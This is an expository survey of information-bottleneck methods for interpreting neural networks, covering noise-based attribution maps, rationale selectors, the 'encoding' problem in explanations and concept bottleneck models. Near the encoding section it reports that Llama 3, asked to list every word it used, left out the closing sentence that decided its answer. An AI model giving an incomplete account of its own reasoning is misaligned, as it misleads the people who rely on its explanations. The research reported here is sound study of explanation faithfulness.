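A representation can lose information because of its shape or because of what the network has learned. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate these causes in nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. A convolutional layer applies the same filters to each small patch of its input. For each layer, the researchers trained a linear decoder to rebuild the patch from the layer's output and measured the share of the patch's variance that the decoder recovered.

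In seven of the networks, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one position, recoverability fell from nearly 100% at the first layer to between 10% and 40% at the last. The most consistent predictor was how much the layer had to compress its input, which Spiridonov and colleagues measure as the number of principal components needed to capture 98% of the variance in the input patches, divided by the number of values in the output. Four layers of ResNet-50 each receive patches of 1,152 numbers and output 128, but recoverability was 85% in one and between 38% and 52% in the others. The patches entering the 85% layer varied along only about half as many directions as those entering the other three, so that layer had less to compress.

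Training made little difference to this measure. Spiridonov and colleagues replaced each layer's trained weights with random ones and fed the layer the same patches. Across 13 cases, including four further networks trained on smaller images, the average change due to training ranged from a loss of 10 percentage points to a gain of 4. It was a loss in 10 cases. These small averages may hide opposing effects. Copying only the directions of the trained weights into a random layer raised recoverability in 11 cases, while copying how often the trained units were active lowered it in all 13.

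These figures concern each layer's own input, not the original image, so a layer can score highly because earlier layers have already removed most of the detail. The linear decoder recovered 98% and 93% of the input to the last convolutional layer in two networks trained on ten classes, but 75% and 49% in the same designs trained on a hundred. Giving those layers random weights produced almost the same differences, so the differences came from the layers' inputs. The earlier layers of the ten-class networks may have already reduced their signals to fewer directions. The linear decoder's figures are also only lower limits, since more flexible decoders recovered more from the layers that compressed their input most.

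### A model without a single target

OLMo2's loss of information during training is compatible with Qwen3-VL-8B still holding the colour of a sphere when the task does not need it. A decline during training is weak evidence of how much information remains at the end, and the two studies also measured different things. The estimator that Conklin and colleagues used measures the broad arrangement of representations, while a probe can pick out a single faint property. With 100 reference directions, the estimator can register at most 6.6 bits per layer. The highest value they found for the current token in any open model was 0.15 of that maximum, or about 1 bit, which is far too little to identify one token among tens of thousands.

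Suppose changing a sphere's colour shifts a tanh unit's output by 0.01. With bins 0.067 wide, the two outputs would usually fall in the same bin, and the measurement would miss the difference. Fedzechkina and colleagues rescaled every logit to the same spread before they trained their probes. If little else affected the unit, rescaling would make even this small shift easy to read. Inputs can therefore cluster, and binned information can fall, while a probe can still recover the information that seems to have been lost.

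The design of these models also favours keeping information. In a transformer, each layer adds its result to the values it received:

T_next = T + f(T)

A residual connection adds a layer's output, f(T), to its input, T. The old values remain in the sum unless f(T) cancels them, so a layer tends to pass on information it does not use, such as colour. Adding a large new component can still change the direction of T considerably, so a measure based on direction could register a loss of information about the original token even though a probe could still recover it.

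The deeper difficulty is deciding what such a model's target is. For the question about the yellow sphere, the other objects are nuisances, but nobody trained the model for that question alone. Conklin and colleagues explain that training adjusts each token's representation to help predict all the text that follows, because later positions can draw on it. A user might next ask about a cube in the corner, or for a description of the whole scene. Relative to everything a user could ask, very few properties of the image are nuisances. Fedzechkina and colleagues regard the proper target for a general-purpose model as an open question.

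The claim that training discards irrelevant information is hard to test in language models. If any property might help with some later question, finding it in the hidden states does not count against the claim. Saxe and colleagues could give a clear answer for their linear network because they built a task in which 70 inputs never mattered. A comparable test of a language model would need a stated range of questions and a property known to be useless for all of them.

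Results from Conklin and colleagues suggest that the choice of target matters. Across 47 open models, the ratio of I(T;Y) to I(X;T) on web text, with the next word as the target Y, had a correlation of 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks. The correlation was only 0.07 for the benchmark that tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Scores on that benchmark correlated more strongly, at 0.39, with how much information the representations held about which of two answers people had preferred.

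## Measuring in bits which inputs a model uses

Destroying some of the information in a model can show whether a prediction needs it, which a probe can't show. Noise is convenient for this because a researcher can calculate a limit on how many bits get through. The variational bottleneck adds noise during training, but adding noise to a trained network can also measure the information it uses.

### Replacing activations with noise

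*Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attribution method that measures in bits which parts of an image a classifier uses. Attribution methods score each part of an input by how much it contributes to one prediction.

Suppose a trained network recognises a lion in a photograph. One of its middle layers holds a grid of positions with several hundred values at each. Let R be one of these values, and let μ and σ be its usual mean and standard deviation, estimated from many images. Schulz and colleagues replace R with

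T = λR + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is Gaussian noise with mean μ and standard deviation σ. When λ is 1, the value passes unchanged. When λ is 0, the next layer receives only noise, which is the same whatever the photograph shows.

The cost of a value is the KL divergence between the distribution of T for this photograph and the distribution of pure noise. If R lies r standard deviations from its mean, the cost in bits is

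log₂(1/(1 − λ)) + [(1 − λ)² + λ²r² − 1] / (2 ln 2)

At λ = 0.5, keeping a value equal to its mean takes 0.46 bits and keeping a value two standard deviations away takes 1.18 bits, so unusual activations take more bits to keep. Averaged over many images, the number of bits is at least the mutual information between R and T.

The method then looks for the values of λ that minimise

L_I + β L_CE

L_I is the information measure summed over all the values in the layer, and L_CE is the usual prediction loss. The network's own weights stay fixed. Here β multiplies L_CE, whereas Schulz and colleagues put the coefficient on L_I. They preferred a coefficient of 10/k, where k is the number of values in the layer, which corresponds to a β of k/10. For ResNet-50, β is about 40,000, which is large because L_I sums about 400,000 terms.

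In the per-image version, every λ starts at about 0.993, so almost all of the signal passes through. Ten steps of optimisation then lower λ wherever the signal isn't needed for the prediction. Each step uses ten copies of the image with different noise, so one heat map takes 100 runs of the network. To avoid a grid-like pattern, the method blurs λ across neighbouring positions. It then adds up the bits at each position and stretches the grid to the size of the photograph. In one map of monkeys in a tree, the monkeys' faces received up to 3 bits per pixel and the tree close to none.

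The trained version uses a second, small network that predicts λ from the classifier's activations at several depths. It learns from the whole ImageNet training set and can then produce a map for a new image without further optimisation.

*Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (2025) objects that different settings of β can give entirely different explanations. For ResNet-50, Schulz and colleagues found similar maps at β = k and β = 10k, but at β = k/1,000 and below, the noise replaced everything and the map was blank.

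### Testing the heat maps

Attribution methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Nobody has a list of the pixels that a trained network uses, so most tests of these methods are indirect.

Schulz and colleagues tested their method on ResNet-50 and VGG-16, another image classifier, against ten baselines. In the degradation test, they divided each image into tiles and replaced them one at a time with a constant value. With a good map, the network's confidence falls quickly when the highest-scoring tiles are replaced first and slowly when the lowest-scoring tiles are replaced first. The test score is the area between the two confidence curves. The box test used 11,849 images in which people had drawn a rectangle around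 the object. If the rectangle held n pixels, the score was the share of the map's n highest-scoring pixels that fell inside it.

| Method | Degradation, ResNet-50 | Degradation, VGG-16 | Box, ResNet-50 | Box, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Best baseline | 0.565 | 0.555 | 0.468 | 0.441 |
| Bottleneck, trained version | 0.536 | 0.490 | 0.484 | 0.437 |
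| Bottleneck, per image | 0.572 | 0.582 | 0.620 | 0.593 |

The degradation scores are for tiles of 8 by 8 pixels. With tiles of 14 by 14, an older method called Guided Grad-CAM scored slightly higher on ResNet-50, by 0.577 to 0.571. In a third test, which hid random sets of pixels, the per-image bottleneck's scores best predicted the drop in the network's output once more than about 2% of the pixels were hidden. Randomising the network's last layer also changed the bottleneck's maps substantially, whereas the maps from two older methods stayed similar even after much of the network was randomised.

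The bottleneck's largest lead was on the box test, which is weak evidence of faithfulness. Schulz and colleagues give the example of a network that might recognise a locomotive by the tracks. A faithful map would then highlight the tracks and score lower on the test, because the tracks lie outside the box around the locomotive.

The degradation test comes closer to measuring what the network uses, but it relies on damaged images unlike those the network saw in training. To have a correct answer to test against, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, set a network's weights by hand. Their network counts the pixels of several colours and names the most common one, so they knew exactly which pixels mattered. Of the methods compared, bottleneck attribution was the most faithful at finding pixels that supported the answer, but they did not test it on pixels that counted against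 the answer. When they also made the network respond randomly to unfamiliar colours, to imitate how trained networks behave on unfamiliar inputs, tests that alter pixels and measure the change in output became unreliable.

### What a score near zero supports

Schulz and colleagues say their method guarantees that the network does not need information from a region that scores zero bits. The next layer receives only noise from that region, so if the classification is still correct, the rest of the layer was enough. They add that the network might still use the region when there is no noise. If a photograph contains two lions, for example, the method can hide one and keep the other. The hidden lion then scores near zero, even if the network uses both when there is no noise.

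A score near zero is weaker evidence that a region is unused than a score of zero, because small amounts add up. A region of 10,000 pixels at 0.01 bits each could hold 100 bits, and naming one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes only 10. A region's total is therefore more informative than its colour on the map. At β = k/10, the average in ResNet-50 was about 0.1 bits per value, or tens of thousands of bits for the whole layer. Much of this may be double counting, since the bound treats neighbouring values as independent when they often carry the same information.

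The noisy network also doesn't always make the same decision as the original. ResNet-50 classified 76.0% of test images correctly without noise and 98.4% with the per-image bottleneck. The optimisation uses the correct label, so it can hide whatever led to a wrong answer. For at least a fifth of the images, the map therefore shows what is enough for the right answer, not why the original network gave a wrong one. The pattern of hidden positions can help to signal the answer, a problem that also affects selectors. The trained version predicts λ without being given the label, and accuracy with it fell to 66.0%.

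Another problem is that a score supports a claim about a position in a middle layer, not about the pixels drawn there, because the two don't correspond neatly. The layer used in ResNet-50 has 28 by 28 positions for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The map draws each position as a square of 8 by 8 pixels, but the position's values can depend on a patch of about 90 by 90, more than a hundred times the area. A low score over part of the mane may only mean that neighbouring positions already carried the same information.

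Moving the bottleneck closer to the input reduces the mixing but makes the measurement less accurate. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a photograph of a broom. In the early layers of VGG-16, the Gaussian approximation overestimates the information so badly that the optimisation removes too much, and the broom fades from the map. To avoid this, they first find the useful signals in a deep layer, then search for a mask on the pixels that lets the same signals through. They also tested both methods on film reviews, using a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word. The mask on the input picked out relevant words, but the hidden-layer bottleneck did not.

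The noise may also distort the scores. It matches the mean and variance of each value separately, but it is independent at each position, whereas neighbouring values in a real photograph vary together. Mixing the signal with noise also lowers the variance. For a fixed λ, the variance becomes λ² + (1 − λ)² times the original, which is half at λ = 0.5. A network that wasn't trained on such activations may respond to them arbitrarily, so a position could score highly because noise there disrupts the network, rather than because the signal carries evidence about lions. Murphy raises this concern about all bottlenecks added after training, and prefers to train the network with the noise in place.

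### A channel for every feature

Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *Interpretability with full complexity by constraining feature information*, do this for data in tables. Each input feature has its own encoder, which turns its value into a noisy message, and the predictor receives all the messages together. For a table with n columns, training minimises

Σ KL[p(tᵢ|xᵢ) ‖ r(tᵢ)] − β log q(y|t₁, …, tₙ)

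The first term adds up the bits that each feature sends, and the second is the prediction loss, which is replaced with squared error when the target is a number. Features cannot mix before they reach the channels, so the bits in each channel are about one named feature. After the channels, the predictor can combine the messages in any way. A single training run starts with the channels almost fully open and lowers β until nothing passes. Reading the run backwards shows which features receive bits first as the budget grows.

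One of their data sets records how many bicycles people rented, along with 12 facts about the date, time and weather. With a total budget of two bits, most of the information came from the hour. The model distinguished commuting times, the middle of the night and the rest of the day. It also used a little information to tell hot weather from cold, but none about the season or whether it was a working day. At four bits, it also used whether it was a working day and could tell the morning commute from the evening one. Between eight and sixteen bits, it used nearly all the information in the hour, measured temperature more finely and distinguished winter from the warmer seasons.

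With four bits of information, the distributed bottleneck model was about as accurate as a neural additive model, which calculates a separate effect for each feature and adds them up. The additive model's typical error was 99.9 rentals. With more information, the distributed bottleneck model's error fell to 38.0, close to the 36.2 of a strong unrestricted model. Unlike the additive model, the distributed bottleneck model can represent how eight in the morning affects rentals differently on a Tuesday than on a Sunday.

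To see what a channel keeps about a feature, Murphy and Bassett compare the messages for each pair of values. If two messages have Gaussian distributions with the same spread s and centres a distance d apart, their overlap is

exp(−d²/(8s²))

An overlap of 1 means the predictor cannot distinguish the two values, and an overlap near 0 means it almost always can. At d = 2s the overlap is 0.61, so the predictor can only partly distinguish them. A channel that carries one bit therefore need not split the values into two separate groups. For the day of the week, the main distinction was between weekdays and the weekend, but some days could be partly confused with both groups.

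This is easier to read than a heat map because the columns already have names. But a low score doesn't show that a feature is unrelated to the outcome, because features overlap. At two bits, the model used no information from the season, but rentals may still be related to the season because temperature provides some of the same information. The method also describes only models trained with these channels, not an existing model trained without them. The explanation can also involve many features. For another data set, where the task is to sort mice into eight groups by their levels of 77 proteins, the model needed information from many proteins at once.

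### Several layers of a vision transformer

Transformers make it harder to match a position to a part of the input, because attention can move information between any two positions. *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to apply bottleneck attribution to transformers, using models that read text. A later method, M2IB, applied it to CLIP, which matches images with captions. *TIB* (2026) builds on M2IB and, like it, places bottlenecks in the ninth layer of both the image encoder and the text encoder.

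The choice of layer affects which inputs the map highlights. *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared maps from different layers of a vision transformer for the same decision. In one photograph, an early layer's map highlighted a barrel, while later layers' maps highlighted the top and then the bottom of the wheels. Maps agreed less the further apart their layers were, and no layer consistently gave the best map.

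Hong and colleagues therefore add noise to a series of layers at once. Each image patch has a single λ that applies to all its values in these layers. A patch can score near zero only if adding noise to it in every one of these layers leaves the classification intact. On ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, this improved results on a test that deletes or restores pixels in order of importance. The deletion score (lower is better) fell from 17.2 to 13.0, and the insertion score (higher is better) rose from 59.1 to 62.6.

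They also used artificial images of birds, in which the parts that define each species are known. The overall score rose from 0.81 to 0.90, mostly because the new maps were much better at separating evidence for one species from evidence for another. The single-layer method was slightly better at finding all the parts that mattered.

Using several layers does not remove the earlier problems. The noise starts several layers into the network, after attention has mixed the patches. The optimisation still fixes the model's mistakes, and with the noise in place, ViT-B correctly classified 88.8% of the images it had originally misclassified.

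### From bits to meaning

A measurement of three bits per pixel on a monkey's face shows where useful information entered, but not whether it concerned the eyes, the texture of the fur or the outline of the head. It also doesn't show whether the information counts for or against a class, since evidence against a class can take as many bits to transmit as evidence for it. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (Murphy and Shrestha, 2026) addresses this second problem by gradually reducing noise on the input and recording how the expected output rises or falls as each feature becomes clearer. The resulting scores show whether a pixel supports the class, but not what the network recognises there.

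The bicycle model reveals more, because the overlaps show which hours it distinguishes. But Murphy and Bassett acknowledge that they cannot say how the model uses these distinctions. The number of bits would be the same whether rentals rose or fell at commuting times.

Murphy trained a vision transformer with a noisy channel behind each of its 36 attention heads. In the most restricted model, only one head transmitted any information, and 99% of patches received less than 0.72 bits from it. Its message was effectively a single number, positive or negative. To work out what the number meant, Murphy looked at the patches with the most extreme values and guessed that the head was marking patches that belonged to a repeated pattern, such as a texture.

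Murphy tested the guess that the head responds to repetition by copying a patch to 4, 16 or 64 other places in the same image. The head's message moved further in the same direction with each increase. Two more models trained from different random starting weights also had a head that seemed to respond to repetition. A slightly less restricted model had four active heads. One responded to the copies in the same way. Another was also sending information but showed no consistent response, so the test ruled out repetition as its message without showing what the message was. With looser limits, the number of active heads rose to 14 and eventually to all 36, and their functions became harder to tell apart.

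## Models that predict from a selected part of the input

Some models use a selector, which reads the whole input and passes only pieces of it to a predictor. Anyone can read these pieces, whereas a person could only guess what Murphy's attention heads were transmitting. Researchers who work on text call the pieces a rationale. Because the predictor receives only the rationale, the words in it are supposed to be the reasons for its prediction.

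### Training a selector

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built such a model for beer reviews, whose writers had rated each beer's appearance, smell and palate. One reviewer, for example, gave five stars for looks and praised "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Nobody told the selector which words to choose. Training minimised

(prediction error)² + λ₁ · (words selected) + λ₂ · (switches between selected and unselected words)

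The λ₁ term keeps the rationale short, and the λ₂ term favours phrases over scattered words. Lei and colleagues assume that a short selection is interpretable, so the objective does not measure interpretability.

A word is either in the rationale or out of it. A tiny change to the selector's weights therefore usually leaves the selection as it was, which gives ordinary training no slope to follow. Lei and colleagues have the selector assign probabilities to the possible selections, draw a few selections z at random, and work out the cost of each. The slope of the expected cost is the average of

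cost(z) × slope of log p(z|x)

Descending this gradient makes selections with higher loss less likely relative to those with lower loss. The gradient estimate is noisy because it depends on which selections are sampled.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, use a smoother approximation. Their method, L2X, explains an existing classifier. Y is that classifier's output, and the selector looks for the k features, X_S, that maximise I(X_S;Y). Since nobody can compute this directly, they train a new predictor alongside the selector, and its success gives a lower limit on the information. In each of k draws, feature i receives a share

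Cᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ)

where pᵢ is the selector's probability for the feature and Gᵢ is random noise. Without the noise, two words with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would get shares of 60% and 40% at τ = 1, but 98% and 2% at τ = 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues used. The shares are nearly all-or-nothing but still change smoothly with the selector's weights.

*Learning to Explain* tested L2X on film reviews averaging 231 words. When the original classifier received only the ten selected words, with the rest blanked out, it reached the same verdict as before on over 90% of reviews. People who saw only those words agreed with the classifier on 84.4% of reviews, excluding those they judged neutral. However, the predictor in L2X imitates a classifier that read the whole review, so words outside the selection may have affected the original decision.

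Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, derive the limit on length from the bottleneck objective. Their selector gives each sentence j a probability of staying, p(mⱼ|x), and training minimises

Σⱼ KL[p(mⱼ|x) ‖ π] − β log q(y|selected sentences)

where π is the target share of sentences, such as 0.2. (They put the weight on the KL term instead.) Keeping every sentence with probability 0.2, whatever it contains, costs nothing. A definite choice costs 2.32 bits for each sentence that stays and 0.32 for each that goes, so picking exactly two sentences out of ten costs 7.2 bits. With a target of 20% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, this objective kept 22% of sentences, whereas a penalty on the number of sentences kept only 4%. Paranjape and colleagues also hide the unselected sentences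 at every layer of the predictor, so attention cannot bring them back in.

### A pixel for cats and a pixel for dogs

Suppose every photograph in a collection shows either a cat or a dog in front of the same grey wall, and the selector may show the predictor only one pixel. The selector can classify the photograph first, then show the top-left pixel for a cat and the top-right pixel for a dog. Both pixels are the same grey, but the predictor can learn that a visible top-left pixel means "cat" and reach full accuracy. The pixel is the predictor's only input, but its grey colour is no evidence that the animal is a cat.

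The representation T in such a model consists of the chosen positions S as well as the values found there, X_S. Its information about the target has two parts:

I(T;Y) = I(S;Y) + I(X_S;Y|S)

In this example the positions alone carry the bit. Positions can generally carry more information than the answer needs. The choice of ten words out of 231 can carry about 56 bits, while the verdict on a film needs only one. The KL term used by Paranjape and colleagues limits how much the choice can reveal about the input, but a budget of 7.2 bits is still more than enough for a one-bit answer.

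Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that joint training favours this outcome. If the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best selector under a penalty on the number of features selected will select at most one. If the label is uncertain, different selections can encode different degrees of confidence. Kolchinsky and colleagues had shown that a copy of the label is an optimal code when the input determines the label, and here the selector encodes that copy in which positions it selects.

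Jethani and colleagues trained L2X to classify MNIST digits from a single pixel, and it was right 96.0% of the time. One pixel's brightness cannot identify a digit so reliably, but the selector can encode the digit in its choice of pixel. A choice among 784 positions can carry up to 9.6 bits, and naming one of ten digits takes about 3.3.

### Scoring selections with random subsets

Jethani and colleagues detect such codes by training a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on inputs in which each feature has an independent 50% chance of being hidden. Because the hiding is random, the positions of the visible features carry no information about the label, so EVAL-X can learn to predict only from their values. They then give it the features the selector chose. In the cat and dog example, EVAL-X would be right half the time.

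They also use a predictor of this kind to train a new selector, REAL-X. The table compares REAL-X on MNIST with three jointly trained methods, L2X, INVASE and BASE-X. BASE-X is a control that resembles REAL-X except that it is jointly trained.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
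| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The same thing happened with chest X-rays, half of which showed an enlarged heart. L2X was right 75.0% of the time with its own predictor and 54.0% with EVAL-X, barely better than guessing. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the others ranged from 2.29 to 3.57.

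Training the evaluator on the selector's own output would not have revealed the problem. *Don't be fooled* (2023) explains that an evaluator trained that way can learn to predict the label from the locations of the removed features.

Jointly trained selectors can also leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. Troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, may determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative. A selector can show only the more informative image and leave out the troponin result, because the choice of image already reveals that result.

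They tested this with artificial data in which one of 11 features acts as a switch between the others. REAL-X always selected the switch, while the jointly trained methods selected it between 24% and 62% of the time. Omitting the switch hardly changed EVAL-X's accuracy. On one data set, its accuracy was 68.6% with REAL-X's selections and 68.5% with BASE-X's, although BASE-X had selected the switch in only 35% of cases.

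### A definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the problem in general terms. Let v be a set of features, a their values, and E_v a variable that equals 1 when the selector chooses exactly that set. The selection is encoding if, for some choices that actually occur,

p(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ p(y | x_v = a)

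In the cat and dog example, a grey top-left pixel leaves the chance of a cat at 50%, but knowing that the selector chose that pixel raises it to 100%. A selector that always shows the same features cannot encode, because its choice never varies. A choice can also vary with the label without encoding. If a selector shows the mane whenever there is a lion, its choice adds no information beyond what the mane already gives.

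Encoding is harder to notice when the selected words look like reasons. Suppose a review says that the writer had a terrible day and thought the film was "not great". A selector could classify the review from "not great" and then show only "terrible", which is a stronger sign of a bad review but describes the day. A person who saw that word would guess the prediction correctly but misunderstand the reason for it. Chen and colleagues measured how often people agreed with the classifier, but this can't rule out encoding because the selector may have picked words to match a prediction it had already made from other words.

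EVAL-X can miss this kind of encoding too. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a method that encodes predictions by choosing words based on how strongly they are associated with a label. With ten words per film review, accuracy under EVAL-X was 83.7%, already too high to be flagged as encoding, and it rose to 92.5% with longer selections.

Puli and colleagues use an example with three fair coins, a, b and c, to show why this test is incomplete. If c lands heads, Y matches a 90% of the time, and if c lands tails, Y matches b 90% of the time. A selector that may show only one coin can show a after heads and b after tails, so the coin it shows matches Y 90% of the time. But a on its own matches Y only 70% of the time, because it is irrelevant when c lands tails. The extra accuracy comes from the selector's choice of coin, which reveals c.

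The table gives the log loss of an ideal EVAL-X for several selections, and the information that the choice of selection adds, I(E_v;Y|x_v). The final column gives Puli and colleagues' STRIPE-X score, which is minus the log loss minus α times the added information. They set α to 20.

| Selection | Encoding? | Log loss, bits | Added by the choice, bits | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c and the coin it points to | No | 0.47 | 0 | −0.47 |
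| Only the coin c points to | Yes | 0.64 | 0.15 | −3.57 |
| Always a | No | 0.88 | 0 | −0.88 |
| Always c | No | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |

The selection with the lowest log loss does not encode, and Puli and colleagues prove that this holds in general when the selection is unrestricted. With a limit of one coin, however, the encoding selection has a lower log loss than both alternatives. STRIPE-X ranks the encoding selection last, but it can still make mistakes in practice because it relies on trained models to estimate the added information.

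Two other tests, ROAR and FRESH, remove the selected features and check whether the remaining features can still predict the label. The encoding selection gets the highest possible score on both, because c and the irrelevant coin don't predict Y once the relevant coin is removed.

Puli and colleagues then built images from four patches, in which the colour of one patch determines which of two animal photographs supplies the label. When they limited REAL-X to one patch, it selected the relevant animal and left out the colour patch in every image. Training with random subsets stops a selector from using meaningless pixels as a code, but under a tight limit the selector can still leave out the patch that determines which animal matters.

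Puli and colleagues found similar behaviour in Llama 3, Meta's open model. They gave it short reviews with one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film. Some ended with "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They told the model to predict the sentiment and list all the words it had used. On more than 70% of the reviews, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but omitted the closing sentence that determined this. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78 in natural-log units, whereas any non-encoding selection would score at least −0.69.

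### Settling on a poor choice together

Encoding can occur even when joint training works perfectly, but training can also get stuck because the selector and predictor adapt to each other. The predictor learns only from the words it receives. If the selector mostly selects colour words early on, the predictor gets better at using colours and never learns to use "gorgeous". Selecting "gorgeous" would then raise the loss, so training pushes the selector back towards colour words.

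*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) reports what may be an example. When Lei and colleagues' method was trained to classify ratings of a beer's appearance from very short rationales, it tended to choose words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". The paper treats this as a sign of failure, because most comments on appearance begin with the colour whether or not the writer liked it. The evidence isn't conclusive, since some colours may go with higher ratings. A clearer case is INVASE, which selected much the same pixels for every digit on MNIST. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to poor optimisation.

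### Agreement with human rationales

Lei and colleagues checked their rationales against 994 reviews in which people had marked what each sentence was about. Of the words selected for appearance, 96% came from sentences about appearance. The figure was 95% for smell and 80% for palate, while an attention-based model scored 88% for smell and 65% for palate. But this test only shows that the selector found the right topic. A selector that chose only colour words, such as "dark-brown", could score close to 100% for appearance.

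Paranjape and colleagues compared the words a model selected with the passages people had marked as evidence. They scored the match with F1, which combines the share of selected words that people also marked with the share of marked words that the model selected. The whole-text figures in the table come from a model that reads the full input, and they appear to count all of it as the rationale.

| Task | Whole text | Selected without human examples | Selected with some human examples |
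|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 38.4 | 53.1 | – |
| Checking factual claims (FEVER) | 33.7 | 42.7 | 63.9 |
| Film reviews | 35.1 | 27.5 | 28.2 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 29.1 | 24.9 | 54.0 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 11.8 | 12.8 | 19.2 |
| Medical trial results | 6.4 | 6.9 | 10.8 |

Without human examples, the bottleneck did clearly better than the whole text on only two of the six tasks. On film reviews and reading comprehension, the selections agreed with people less than the whole text did. Using the selections also made the model somewhat less accurate, with its score on film reviews falling from 91.0 to 84.0.

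When a quarter of the training examples included human rationales, agreement between the selected text and the human rationales rose sharply on factual claims and reading comprehension, and prediction scores on those tasks came close to those of the model that read the full input. This supervision makes it harder for the selector to encode the answer in its choice of text. But agreement still measures plausibility, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. A predictor could receive exactly the sentence a person would have marked and still base its answer on an incidental word in it.

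### A bounded channel for brain recordings

A recent medical model combines selection with a limit on information. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Only from Selected Evidence*, use it to diagnose conditions from EEG, a recording of electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. A pretrained network first computes a list of values for each electrode and each segment of time. The selector then gives every electrode and every segment a gate between 0 and 1, which sets its weight in an average. From these averages, the model computes a noisy representation T of 64 numbers, and the classifier receives nothing else. As in the variational bottleneck, the penalty limits how much information can get through:

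I(Ŷ;X) ≤ average KL[p(t|x) ‖ r(t)]

where Ŷ is the model's prediction. The restriction did not reduce accuracy. In detecting abnormal recordings, the model had a balanced accuracy (the average over the classes) of 80.7%, compared with 79.0% for a linear classifier with unrestricted access to the pretrained network's output.

The bound doesn't exclude encoding, because it limits how much information is conveyed, not how it is conveyed. On the abnormality task, the KL ended at 43.9, or about 63 bits if it is in natural-log units, while the answer needs only one bit. The bound also applies only with noise, as in training, but for diagnosis the model uses the mean of T without noise.

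Because the gates multiply the signal, the selector could encode the answer by opening all the gates wider for one class, and the classifier could then infer the answer from the size of the averages. Wang and colleagues found that on the abnormality task, the gates were about twice as open for abnormal recordings as for normal ones in every region of the scalp.

For Alzheimer's disease, they trained a simple classifier on the 58 electrode gates, without any of the EEG signal. Across three training runs, it distinguished patients from healthy people with a balanced accuracy of 88.8% to 97.9%, whereas the model itself averaged 77.4%. The gates therefore hold a lot of information about the diagnosis. Some of it may come from recognising individuals, since on the abnormality task the person could be identified from the electrode gates 30.9% of the time, against 0.4% by chance. These results don't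 prove encoding as Puli and colleagues define it, because legitimate evidence can also appear at different electrodes in different conditions. Proof would require showing that the gates add information about the diagnosis once the selected signal is known, and none of the five audits that Wang and colleagues propose tests this.

Gates can also fail to select anything. Wang and colleagues prove that gates identical for every patient can satisfy the penalties meant to keep them sparse and stable, and they acknowledge that the bottleneck does not rule this out. In their data on cerebrovascular disease, the time gates stayed almost constant at 0.998. Closing them completely lowered balanced accuracy by only 7.3 percentage points.

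They also compared the electrode gates with the regions where clinicians expect to find evidence. The gates matched those regions for abnormal recordings, depression and cerebrovascular disease, but not for seizures or the stages of cognitive decline. For seizures, the gates opened widest over the centre and back of the head instead of the expected front and sides, yet the model's balanced accuracy of 76.4% was still the best of the methods they compared.

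## Layers trained to carry human concepts, and what else they carry

A person can see which words or electrodes a selector passes on, but must still guess how the predictor used them. A concept bottleneck model is meant to remove this guesswork by having people decide in advance what each unit of the layer stands for. For example, a model that grades knee X-rays might first predict whether the joint space has narrowed and whether there are bone spurs, then predict the severity of arthritis from those predictions alone.

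### Concepts first, then the target

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived an older idea for modern neural networks in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They resize one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept, and train each unit to match people's labels for that concept. The model needs these labels only during training. The units' outputs are the concept scores, which form the model's representation, T.

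Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the concepts, and the predictor learns the target from the true concept labels. The predictor meets the encoder's scores only at test time. In sequential training, the encoder learns first and the predictor then learns from its scores, so it can adapt to the encoder's usual mistakes. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

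prediction loss + λ · Σⱼ (loss on concept j)

When λ is close to zero, the concept labels have almost no influence and the result is an ordinary network. A very large λ amounts to sequential training.

They tested the method on two data sets. The first has 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten features that radiologists graded and an overall severity from 0 to 3. The second, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as "has a black wing". In the table, the concept error for the ordinary network comes from linear probes.

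| Training | Typical error in knee severity | Species wrong | Bird attributes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
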